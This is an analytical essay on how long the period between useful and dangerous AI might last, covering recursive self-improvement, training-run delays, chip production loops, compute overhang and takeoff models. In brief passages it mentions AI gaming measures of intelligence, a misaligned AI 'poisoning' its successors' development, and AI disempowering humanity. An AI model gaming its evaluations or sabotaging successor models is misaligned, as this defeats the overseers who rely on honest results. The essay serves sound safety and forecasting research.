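Cindy Wu objected to Patel that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that an AI can improve on without cheating. Patel replies that general measures exist, such as a model's loss on text it has not seen, how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Loss is a weaker measure than Patel suggests, because GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but very different abilities. The other two are closer to what people mean by intelligence, but an AI might be able to game them, and a developer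 who trained one to do well on them would soon find out.

### Is the loop strong enough?

All these brakes act on one quantity, the extra research a developer gets from a more capable model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses it to test whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. The condition is a product of three terms:

return to research effort × gain in research effort per gain in capability × gain in capability per gain in algorithmic efficiency > 1

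The first term corresponds to *r*, and the paper sets it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both grew about threefold a year. The third term is about 6.5 when capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second must then be at least 1/6.5, so one more point on the index has to raise research output by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching between them would have had to make Anthropic about 15% more productive.

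The actual gain seems smaller. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive over that period. If that estimate is right, each point corresponds to a 9% increase in productivity, compounded.

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam uses this model to make the sceptics' case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), concluding that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that returns diminish sharply, and that developers need exponentially growing resources, and perhaps ever better AI, to keep up the current pace.

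If each point falls short of the 15% threshold by as much as Naam says, it adds between 1.5% and 3%, and 16 points make research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That range is believable, but the fourfold estimate is probably too high, and it describes people's own work, not the experiments they wait for. Kwa's central estimate is that AI makes researchers about 2.5 times as fast. If labour and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, research output rises by a factor of about 1.6, the square root of 2.5.

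Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also doubts that many agents working in parallel will dramatically increase capability, and the NanoGPT results support this view. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, likewise accepts that AI is improving itself but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff.

The threshold is uncertain because published estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, with everything else unchanged, the required gain drops from 15% to about 7%, and the loop falls short by a factor of two to five instead of five to ten. An average over 16 points also hides any recent increase. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.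 Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

More importantly, the window can be short even if the sceptics are right about the loop. At the recent pace, with no further acceleration, AI would cross three orders of magnitude in about three years. Lambert himself expects at least a year of rapid progress at the frontier, which would use up a good part of that time.

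### Testing in the real world

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025) that one brake lies outside the AI companies, because an AI that books flights or does legal work has to learn from its failures on real tasks in real organisations. Collecting that experience takes time, and few people want to be subjected to a system's early mistakes. This slows progress most where errors are expensive. A shopping agent that buys the wrong thing wastes money, whereas a poor report from a research tool wastes a few minutes.

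Cotra replied that AI may be able to transfer skills from tasks that are easy to practice. A model that has had ten million practice runs in video games and other simulations might need 10,000 examples of real legal work instead of ten million. She also doubted that companies would take the time to build reliable products. They might earn just enough to keep operating, use their AI for AI research, and deploy it in other industries once it could learn new jobs quickly, which would give people outside the companies little warning.

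Narayanan and Cotra were also considering different moments. Narayanan was thinking of the time AI takes to spread through the whole economy, which depends on how quickly cautious industries such as medicine and law adopt it. Cotra was asking where the first explosive consequences would appear, and harmful uses don't require regulators' approval or willing customers. Her question is more relevant to the danger threshold. Real-world testing would delay that threshold only if AI needed real-world practice to develop the dangerous abilities.

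Narayanan named several things that would change his mind. One was a real-world skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, that developers had built almost entirely in the laboratory. Another was evidence from inside AI companies that they were rapidly deferring to AI across broad areas, even to lead teams and move large sums of money. The rising share of AI-led work at Anthropic is partial evidence of such deference, but it covers AI research, where practice is easiest, and doesn't show how well the skills transfer to other work. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, observes that GPT-6 can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but still cannot do a video editor's job.

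If Narayanan is right, the window is longer and safer. Cotra agreed that she would prefer a world in which AI needed vast amounts of data for every job, because the main harms would appear in smaller forms first, and people could practise dealing with them with help from earlier AIs.

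## Training runs and other steps that take serial time

More chips and AI researchers let a developer do more things at once, but some steps can't start until others finish. Serial time is the time such a chain of steps takes, however many workers are available. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times.

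The training run for a new model is probably the most important serial step in AI development. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier run can take three months or more. If developers can reach the danger threshold only by training new models one after another, these runs set a minimum length for the alignment research window. Suppose the gap between the thresholds spans four generations of models, and each takes three months to train. Even if AI researchers did everything else instantly, the window would last a year.

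If each generation brings a larger gain, fewer generations fit into the gap and the minimum falls. For a gap of three orders of magnitude in effective compute and runs of three months:

| Gain in effective compute per generation | Generations | Minimum window |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6-fold | 4 | 12 months |
| 10-fold | 3 | 9 months |
| 32-fold | 2 | 6 months |
| 1,000-fold | 1 | 3 months |

Training time matters more as the rest of the work speeds up. Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) put the time between frontier models at one to two years. Suppose a generation takes 12 months of research followed by three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the generation takes 4.2 months instead of 15, so progress is only 3.6 times faster. Another tenfold speed-up of the research would save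 only about one more month. In practice, researchers keep working while a model trains, so the two steps overlap.

### How long a run has to be

Developers choose three-month training runs to suit current conditions. A longer run uses more computation, but it has to start earlier, with older algorithms and chips. Epoch AI estimated in July 2025 that the training time of frontier language models had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months were not worth it.

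A short calculation reproduces that limit. Let *g* be the yearly growth rate of algorithms and hardware combined, and *D* the length in years of a run that must finish on a fixed date. Then

effective compute of the run ∝ *D* × e^(−*gD*)

This is largest when *D* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and computation per dollar 1.35-fold, which makes *g* about 1.4 and the best run length 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, *g* would be about 11.3 and the best length about one month. A model that took months to train during a takeoff would be out of date by the time it was finished, so developers would want shorter runs, as Eth and Davidson also argue in their analysis for Forethought.

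Better algorithms also make shorter runs possible. If a new method needs a tenth of the computation to reach the same capability, a 90-day run takes 9 days on the same chips. But this uses the whole gain for speed, so the new model is no more capable than the old one would have been, and AI is no closer to the danger threshold. Developers can also split a gain between speed and capability. In Eth and Davidson's example, a 30-fold improvement makes a two-month run three times shorter and leaves a tenfold gain for a more capable model.

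### What retraining costs the feedback loop

Forethought's retraining note calculates how much an acceleration slows when some software progress must go toward shortening training runs. In Davidson's central case, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which requires one more doubling. The total rises from five doublings to six, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining slows the most extreme scenarios much more, because if one doubling were otherwise enough, it would raise the total to two.

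The same reasoning applies to the accelerating case of Chan and colleagues, where the growth law gave a window of 18 months and the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings. Retraining raises that number to 3.6 and lengthens the window to about 25 months. By the end, progress is about 15 times as fast as at the start, so a training run that used to take 90 days must take only six. If runs can't be shortened that much, the window lasts longer.

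Developers may not be able to keep shortening training runs by adding chips. Training adjusts a model in many small updates, and each update starts from the result of the last. Developers can split the work within an update across more chips, but they cannot start the next update early. Trammell similarly argues that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments at once, but that only technical advances, such as faster chips, shorten each one. Forethought warns that retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more if developers cannot spread training over enough chips.

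The note also includes a spreadsheet model of sudden automation, in which AI takes over all AI research while training runs are still long. Half of the chips do research and the other half keep training the same AI with the latest algorithms. At first this changes little, because a few more weeks of training add only modestly to the 100 days that the AI has already had. The table gives the months until software quality becomes infinite in the model:

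| Software doublings needed for the pace to double | Without retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

These figures are longer than the corresponding windows because AI would cross the danger threshold before software quality became infinite. But much of the delay comes early, so it would lengthen the window too. The actual delay may be longer than in the model, where the developer always adds training to an existing AI and never has to start from scratch.

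Retraining doubles or triples the time here but adds only 20% in the first calculation, because that one assumes developers shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up. AI's growing share of research at Anthropic suggests gradual automation. But Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that frontier runs could still take three months or more, so developers may not have started to shorten them. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless runs already take only about a month when full automation arrives, or developers can greatly improve AIs without retraining.

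### Improving a model without retraining

A developer can improve a finished model by giving it better tools and prompts, or by training it further on particular skills. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single innovation of this kind often improved performance in a particular domain by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally by as much as a hundredfold increase or so. A fivefold increase is 0.7 orders of magnitude, nearly as much as one of the four generations in the first example. The step from GPT-4o to o3 also suggests that developers may be able to cover much of the distance to the danger threshold without a new pretraining run.

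Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far repeated post-training can go, and that direct evidence is lacking on how much lengthy processes slow AI progress. Post-training can also take a lot of serial time. If a model learns from tasks that take it a day to attempt, and needs a hundred rounds, each building on the last, the training takes a hundred days.

Ord doubts that the quickest methods of self-improvement can sustain an intelligence explosion on their own. An AI could redesign its own scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent, within seconds and then use the new scaffold to design a better one. But the scaffold is a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

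### The time once round the loop

Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time a feedback loop takes to complete one round. It ranges from seconds for scaffolds, through months for pretraining, to decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple explosion that depends on each round of improvement taking less time than the last. Suppose AI does the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If no round could take less than three months, the first four doublings would still take 45 months, but after that the growth rate would stop rising. Speed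 would double every three months, or grow 16-fold a year, which is still faster than the recent growth of effective compute.

Ord thinks generation times very likely have a minimum, which would keep growth finite. In an explosion, he expects progress to grow exponentially at the human pace at first, then accelerate as AI shortens each generation. Once generations can't get any shorter, he expects growth to become exponential again at a much faster rate, and eventually level off.

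That steady phase requires each generation to bring the same proportional gain. If the gains keep growing, progress accelerates even with a fixed generation time. Suppose four three-month generations bring gains of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 orders of magnitude, which add up to three. The doubling time of effective compute then falls from 4.5 months in the first generation to 17 days in the fourth. Doubling times alone are therefore not enough to work out how many more models developers will train before reaching the danger threshold. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times for both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

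### How many researchers can work at once

Research may not divide into enough separate tasks for millions of AIs. Two teams that discover the same algorithm achieve no more than one team would have. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful tasks at the same time and then combine the results. In the growth law, each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, finds this implausible and adds a ceiling. In his model, effective research effort is the labour available or the amount that existing tools can divide up and coordinate, whichever is smaller. If those tools can keep only a million AI researchers usefully busy, a company with 20 million gets no more done than a company with one million.

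Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example. The effect on the software feedback loop depends on how fast these tools improve. If they improve as fast as the workforce grows, the growth law holds as before. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technological frontier advances, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If they improve just fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation raises the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Even then, a large one-time rise in the pace could make the window short.

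Historical estimates of *r* are not enough to determine which case applies. Trammell thinks coordination tools have usually kept up with the supply of human researchers, so past data are of little use for predicting what happens when the supply of researchers suddenly becomes enormous. In his model, an *r* below 1 would still rule out an explosion from software alone, but an *r* above 1 no longer guarantees one.

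AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make their AIs more varied than any human team. A single AI with better judgement could also speed up research without more parallel work.

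Nobody has measured where the ceiling lies. When the agents in METR's test on speeding up the training of NanoGPT stopped improving, they may have run out of easy ideas. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT one, for a fixed period. This would show when additional agents begin to duplicate each other's work.

### Alignment research with a deadline for each generation

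When AI improves in steps, alignment researchers face a series of deadlines, because a method that changes how a model learns during pretraining must be ready before the run begins. In the example with four generations, the first run starts as the window opens, before AI has helped with any alignment research, and the last starts nine months later. Within the 12-month window, only research done in the first nine months can influence how the last model learns from the beginning. With two generations, only research done in the first three months of a six-month window can do this. With one generation, the only run starts before AI has helped with any alignment research.

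Alignment results that arrive too late for a pretraining run are still useful. Developers shape much of a model's behaviour in post-training, and they can improve their monitoring or decide not to use the model. But fixing a fault that comes from pretraining may take another run.

Each generation also lets researchers test whether a method that worked on one model works on a more capable one. Four generations allow three such tests before the dangerous model arrives, and a single jump allows none. A method that passes all three tests could still easily fail on the fourth model if the last step is much larger. In the example with growing gains, the first three steps multiply effective compute by 1.6, 2.5 and 6.3, and the last multiplies it by 40. Ord adds that larger jumps between releases take away society's chance to learn from harm done by moderately powerful AIs.

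A faster takeoff can involve as many model generations as a slower one. If developers set the length of each run by the 1/*g* rule, algorithms and hardware improve about 2.7-fold during every run, however fast the takeoff is. With a constant budget and one run after another, three orders of magnitude of improvement take about seven runs, whether each lasts nine months or one. With one-month runs, alignment researchers would get the same number of tests but about an eighth of the time for each, and a six-week project would always finish after the next model had begun training.

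More generations can also add risk, because each model helps to build the next. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could "poison" the development of its successors. If every handover from one model to the next had an independent 95% chance of going well, four in a row would succeed 81% of the time and ten only 60%. Smaller steps are safer overall only if they make each handover reliable enough to offset the larger number of handovers.

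Repeated post-training would make these deadlines less distinct. Developers could apply a new alignment method in any week, but the model would change before a month-long safety test was finished. They could restore the deadlines by freezing each version and pausing before they train the next. In the four-generation example, a one-month pause before every run would lengthen the window from 12 months to 16, and the last run would start after 13 months instead of nine.

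## Chips, factories and power

The longest delays in AI development occur outside the AI companies. A frontier training run takes months, but a new chip factory takes years. The length of the window therefore depends on whether AI can reach the danger threshold on existing chips or needs more and better ones. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides the process into three feedback loops.

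### Three loops with different delays

The software loop runs on whatever chips are available. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which builds machines for the factories). The same factories then make better chips, which can run more and better AIs. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows too.

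| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and printing new chips: many months | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Building factories: years | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth |

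The chance of acceleration rises to 75% with software and chip technology combined, and to 90% with all three loops. The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots, whereas good ideas for software may run out. These chances are rough judgements that leave out regulation and conflict.

AI will probably automate the loops in the order the table lists them. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Much of the knowledge needed to make chips passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and testing it requires physical experiments. Chip production also needs advanced robotics, where progress has been relatively slow.

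Adding a hardware loop can only speed AI up. A takeoff that needs one is slow because the software loop was too weak to produce it sooner. For example, suppose software doesn't improve, AI designs a chip four times as powerful every year, and each year the factories make as many chips as existed at the start. Total computing power is then 5 times its original level after one year, 21 times after two, 85 times after three and 341 times after four. It takes more than four and a half years to grow a thousandfold, even though a fourfold yearly improvement is far above the recent yearly gain in computation per dollar. If AI also needs new factories, several years may pass before the first one opens.

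In one scenario that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find plausible, software progress is fast for about three orders of magnitude and then slows, leaving further progress to hardware. If the thresholds are three orders of magnitude apart, AI crosses the whole gap during the fast phase, and the window may last only months. If they are four apart and computing power keeps doubling every nine months, hardware alone takes about two and a half years to cover the last order of magnitude. An error of one order of magnitude in the estimated gap could therefore change the window from months to years.

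The delays could also shrink. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe a rapid scenario in which software improves by six orders of magnitude or more and the resulting AIs find much faster ways to make chips. They point out that fruit flies and their brains can double in number within days, so nature already replicates computing hardware far faster than factories do. But an AI able to rebuild the chip industry that quickly would probably have passed the danger threshold already, so faster factories would have very little effect on the length of the window, though they would matter a great deal afterwards.

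### When automating research makes growth explosive

Hardware research deserves attention even if software comes first, because it has had unusually high returns. Historically, each doubling of research resources doubled computation per dollar about five times. Part of that gain came from equipment and experiments, so extra thinking alone would achieve less.

A simple version of the growth law shows how the loops reinforce each other. Let *f* be the share of research tasks that AI can do in both fields, and suppose that spending on chips stays constant and AI and human work combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Each doubling of AI labour then raises research effort by *f* doublings. That effort improves software and chips, and both allow more AI labour. Progress accelerates if

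*f* × (*r* for software + *r* for chips) > 1

With full automation, *f* is 1, so a software loop with an *r* of 0.7 would fade if it ran alone but accelerate if chips added more than 0.3. If *r* were 1.4 for software and 5 for chips, AI would need to do only about 16% of the tasks in each field for progress to accelerate.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this reasoning to the whole economy. Their model adds a financial loop, in which higher output pays for more research and computers. They call growth explosive when the growth rate keeps rising. Whether this happens depends on labour's share of income, the returns to research in each field, and the share of tasks that AI does in each part of the economy.

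*Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for explosive growth at only 13% of tasks if AI automates every sector equally. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating 13% would remove the limit on it. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards the threshold as automating one in final goods production.

The 13% is low largely because the model lets AI labour make up for missing human labour. When the remaining human tasks are bottlenecks, growth can still explode, but only if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

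Just above the threshold, output might still take many decades to run away. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity, meaning infinite output in the model, within six years. Six years is therefore closer to an upper limit on the alignment research window in that simulation than an estimate of it. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks that could make the window longer.

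### How fast computing power is growing

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026. At that rate, it doubles about every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

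Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents had risen 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity had risen 2.6-fold. The rates differ because running agents also depends on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips. For the software loop, the number of AI researchers that could be run is therefore growing faster than the computation available for their experiments, even before any improvement in algorithms.

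Shortages of components and money could slow this growth. Epoch AI found that the shortages in 2025 were in high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the pieces of a chip together, rather than in the processors themselves. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. The companies would then need savings or outside finance to keep building at the same pace.

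### Why hardware can lengthen or shorten the window

Slower chip growth lengthens the window by reducing one of the two sources of effective compute. How much longer the window gets depends on how fast the other source, software, is improving. The table shows how long effective compute takes to grow by three orders of magnitude, first with software efficiency doubling every eight months, the recent pace calculated earlier, and then with software progress ten times as fast.

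| Computing power doubles every | Window at the recent software pace | Window with software ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 37 months | 7.2 months |
| 9 months | 42 months | 7.3 months |
| 18 months | 55 months | 7.6 months |
| It stops growing | 80 months | 8.0 months |

At the recent pace of software progress, stopping chip growth nearly doubles a 42-month window, but once AI has made software progress ten times as fast, it adds only about three weeks. These figures understate the effect, because software researchers also need compute for experiments. After a year without new chips, the stock would be 2.5 times smaller than otherwise. With a weight of 0.45 on experiment compute, software progress would then run at about two-thirds of the pace it would have had with continued chip growth. If AI researchers also did all the work, and research scaled in proportion to the chips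 they shared, that pace could fall to two-fifths. But the shortfall has little time to build up in an eight-month window.

Existing chips have the opposite effect. By early 2026, the world had AI computing power equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Owners can apply a software gain to all of these chips at once, so each gain provides more AI labour when the stock is larger.

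The length of the window depends partly on when full automation arrives. Suppose it arrives a year later than it could have, with 2.5 times as many chips in place. If research speeds up in proportion, an 18-month window shrinks to about 7 months. Chip growth before the window opens can therefore shorten the window more than chip growth during it.

### The case for starting early

That possibility underlies an influential argument for building advanced AI soon. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest path was for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive soon ("short timelines") with a slow takeoff. The 2023 essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning without fully endorsing it.

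The essay's central concept is compute overhang, the computing power that developers could use for advanced AI but don't yet. If algorithms or permission to train arrive late, developers can apply all the accumulated chips at once, and capability jumps. Starting early lets developers use chips as they appear, so capability rises more gradually. The essay also argues that coordination is easier while a few cautious Western companies lead the field, and that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it because researchers can experiment on much more powerful systems. On this view, giving up some time now for more time later can be worthwhile.

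A worked example shows when the trade makes sense. Suppose developers halt large training runs for two years just before AI reaches the useful threshold, then train on everything they have accumulated. Without the halt, the window would last 42 months. Ignoring the length of the first new run, the results are:

| What stops for two years | Window after the halt | Delay in reaching the danger threshold |
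|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 18 months | None |
| Training runs and algorithm research | 31 months | 13 months |
| Training runs, algorithm research and growth in computing power | 42 months | 24 months |

If only the training runs stop, the overhang argument is right. AI returns to its old path as soon as the halt ends, so the halt replaces two years of the window with two years without useful AI. If algorithm research stops as well, the halt adds 24 months before the window and removes about 11 months within it, so it is worthwhile unless a month in the window is worth more than about 2.2 months before it. One reader of the essay guessed that time in takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, in which case the halt would do more harm than good. If computing power also stops growing, there is no overhang, and the halt is a clear gain on these assumptions.

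The argument is thus an objection to pausing training while chips pile up. It is a reason to build chips more slowly rather than faster.

It is harder to judge whether the overhang is small today. Few chips seem to be idle, since Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found demand for AI output growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Leading developers are also taking a growing share of the available chips, which leaves less for them to take from others in a sudden expansion. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But a company could move busy chips from customers to research within days if it thought the research was worth more, so high demand is weak evidence that a jump is impossible.

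The coordination claim has partly held up. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so large projects remain concentrated and relatively visible. However, the essay concedes that racing between developers could undo the advantage of starting early. Another reader objected that a company can choose to hurry but cannot choose a slow takeoff, because the technology largely sets the speed. If takeoff is driven by software, hurrying brings the research window forward but may do little to lengthen it.

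### What a later date implies

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and predicts a slower takeoff the later automation comes. One reason is that the fast software loop is likely to start first, so an intelligence explosion that comes late is more likely to depend on chip production. The other is that if each improvement in intelligence is difficult or expensive, AI takes longer both to reach human level and to move beyond it. Planned Obsolescence also predicts that slow takeoffs will go with long timelines.

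In the 2027 case, Forethought expects little time to use human-level AI workers under human control before superintelligence arrives. In the 2045 case, society might employ large numbers of them during the takeoff. The later dates also have drawbacks, including more years of exposure to risks such as engineered pandemics. By then, AI might also be a different kind of system that is harder to align than today's language models.

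The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different reasons for AI arriving late. Forethought argues that if AI turns out to arrive late, that would be evidence that it is hard to improve, and hence that takeoff will be slow. The overhang argument is about people delaying an AI they could already build, which does not make the technology any harder and may allow chips to accumulate. So nobody can obtain Forethought's slow takeoff just by waiting, and the overhang argument does not show that the window would be short if AI naturally came late.

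### What slower data centre building would change

Slower building would reduce the number of AIs and experiments that companies can run. It would also limit the size of the largest training runs. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Developers who could not extend those sites would have to train for longer, link several sites or settle for smaller models. Slower growth before the window opens would also leave less computing capacity for the software loop to use.

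A delay in the supply of chips or power would not remove chips that are already running, and AI could keep improving the software on them. Computing power might also keep growing, because owners can replace old chips with better ones in existing buildings. The effect also depends on where the delay occurs. If factories keep making chips while data centres wait for power, the chips collect in warehouses and add to the overhang. Slowing the supply of chips avoids this, and governments can do it in more places, because the supply chain runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States.

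Slower growth in computing power helps most if the software loop fades before AI becomes dangerous. In the earlier case, the gap is four orders of magnitude and hardware has to supply the last one. If computing power doubled every eighteen months instead of every nine, that last stage would take five years instead of two and a half.

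## What takeoff models say about the length of the interval

Several forecasters have built models that combine research labour, experiment compute, hardware and diminishing returns to calculate how long a takeoff would last. Each model measures the time between its own milestones, such as AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks or AI that can replace every researcher at a company, rather than the length of the alignment research window. Estimating the window from these results requires some idea of where the milestones lie relative to the useful and danger thresholds.

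### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Davidson's 2023 model measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Davidson put the chance of a takeoff shorter than three months at about 10%, shorter than a year at 25%, shorter than three years at 50% and shorter than ten years at 80%.

These odds depend on which tasks one counts. If takeoff is measured from when AI can do 20% of AI research to when it can do all of it, the chance of a takeoff within a year drops to 10%, and within three years to 30%. Davidson expected AI to automate its own field first, so when it could do a fifth of ordinary work, it would already be doing more than a fifth of AI research, and progress would be faster. Counting research tasks is probably the better guide to the window, since alignment researchers need an AI that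 can do research.

The odds also depend on how much computation human-level AI requires. Davidson's median estimate was 10^36 operations using 2020 algorithms. If 10^31 were enough, he gave a 40% chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year and a 70% chance of one lasting less than three. His model originally put human-level AI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and versions of his model with newer data give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. These earlier dates do not prove that the requirement is low, because faster improvement would bring the date forward anyway.

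Davidson expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. If so, the danger threshold lies in the last part of the interval, and the window closes somewhat before the takeoff ends. Davidson also thought that AI would go from human level to superintelligence in less than a year unless people chose to slow down, because developers would have so much AI labour. Most of that time would probably come after the window had closed.

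### Simulating progress after full automation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, begins at full automation and holds the stock of chips fixed. It defines the starting point by assuming that the company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. The results then depend mostly on three uncertain inputs.

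The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves once these AIs start work. Five AI researchers gave estimates equivalent to a tenfold speed-up on average, but their ratings of the separate sources of gain, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied 28-fold. A simple formula gives 15-fold. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by the square root of 30, or about 5.5, and having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only another 2.8 because they partly duplicate each other's work. Forethought chose a lower range, from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, because weaker AIs will already have found many of the easy improvements.

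The returns to research effort, *r*, range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. This version of *r* already accounts for the fixed supply of experiment compute, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. To get the median, Forethought started with the figure of 1.4 for image recognition, raised it to 4, and then lowered it to 1.2, mostly for the same reasons as in its earlier estimate.

The last input is how much software can improve between the first AIs that automate research and the physical limit. A human brain uses perhaps 10^24 operations during a lifetime of learning. If those first AIs take 10^28 operations to train, software could improve by about four orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as people do. Human learning is also far from ideal, because people see little data, spend few hours studying any one subject and have brains that evolved under tight physical constraints.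 Forethought added up guesses for these factors and got another 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. It then cut the upper figure to 10, partly to avoid counting some gains twice, and arrived at a total of 6 to 16.

The simulation then moves forward one doubling of software at a time. Software had recently doubled every three months, so with a speed-up of 8 the first doubling takes about 11 days. After that,

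next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

where *p*, with a median of 0.3, says how strongly the pace responds to extra labour. After each doubling, *r* falls slightly, and it reaches zero when software reaches its limit.

Forethought ran this model with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. It found a chance of about 60% that AI would make at least three years of progress within one year, and about 40% that it would make that much within four months. For at least ten years of progress, the chances were about 20% within one year and 10% within four months. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall pace, when effective compute grew about tenfold annually, so three years of progress equals three orders of magnitude, the gap used in the earlier examples. If the window opened at full automation and the gap were that wide, the window would more likely than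 not last less than a year.

### What the simulation depends on

The one-year results depend mostly on the guess about the initial speed-up and little on the feedback loop. Suppose software kept its initial pace for the whole year. Since software produced only half of recent progress and the chips no longer improve, three years of progress would require a speed-up of 6, and ten years would require a speed-up of 20. Forethought's distribution makes each doubling between 2 and 32 equally likely, so the chances of exceeding these speed-ups are 60% and 17%. The full simulation, which includes the feedback loop, gives 57% and 18%. The results are similar because, over a year, the runs in which progress accelerates and those in which it fades roughly offset each other.

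The loop matters more for the shortest windows. At a steady pace, the chance of three years of progress within four months would be 21%, about half the simulation's figure, and ten years of progress within four months would be impossible.

The table applies Forethought's formula to a gap of three orders of magnitude, with the other inputs at their medians:

| Returns to research effort (*r*) at the start | Initial speed-up of 2 | Speed-up of 8 | Speed-up of 32 |
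|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 49 years | 12 years | 3 years |
| 1.2 | 29 months | 7 months | 2 months |
| 2.4 | 13 months | 3 months | Under a month |

Doubling *r* from its median roughly halves the window, while halving *r* makes the window about 20 times as long. The longest times in the table are unrealistic because developers would keep adding chips. If computing power kept contributing half an order of magnitude of progress a year, it alone would close the gap in six years.

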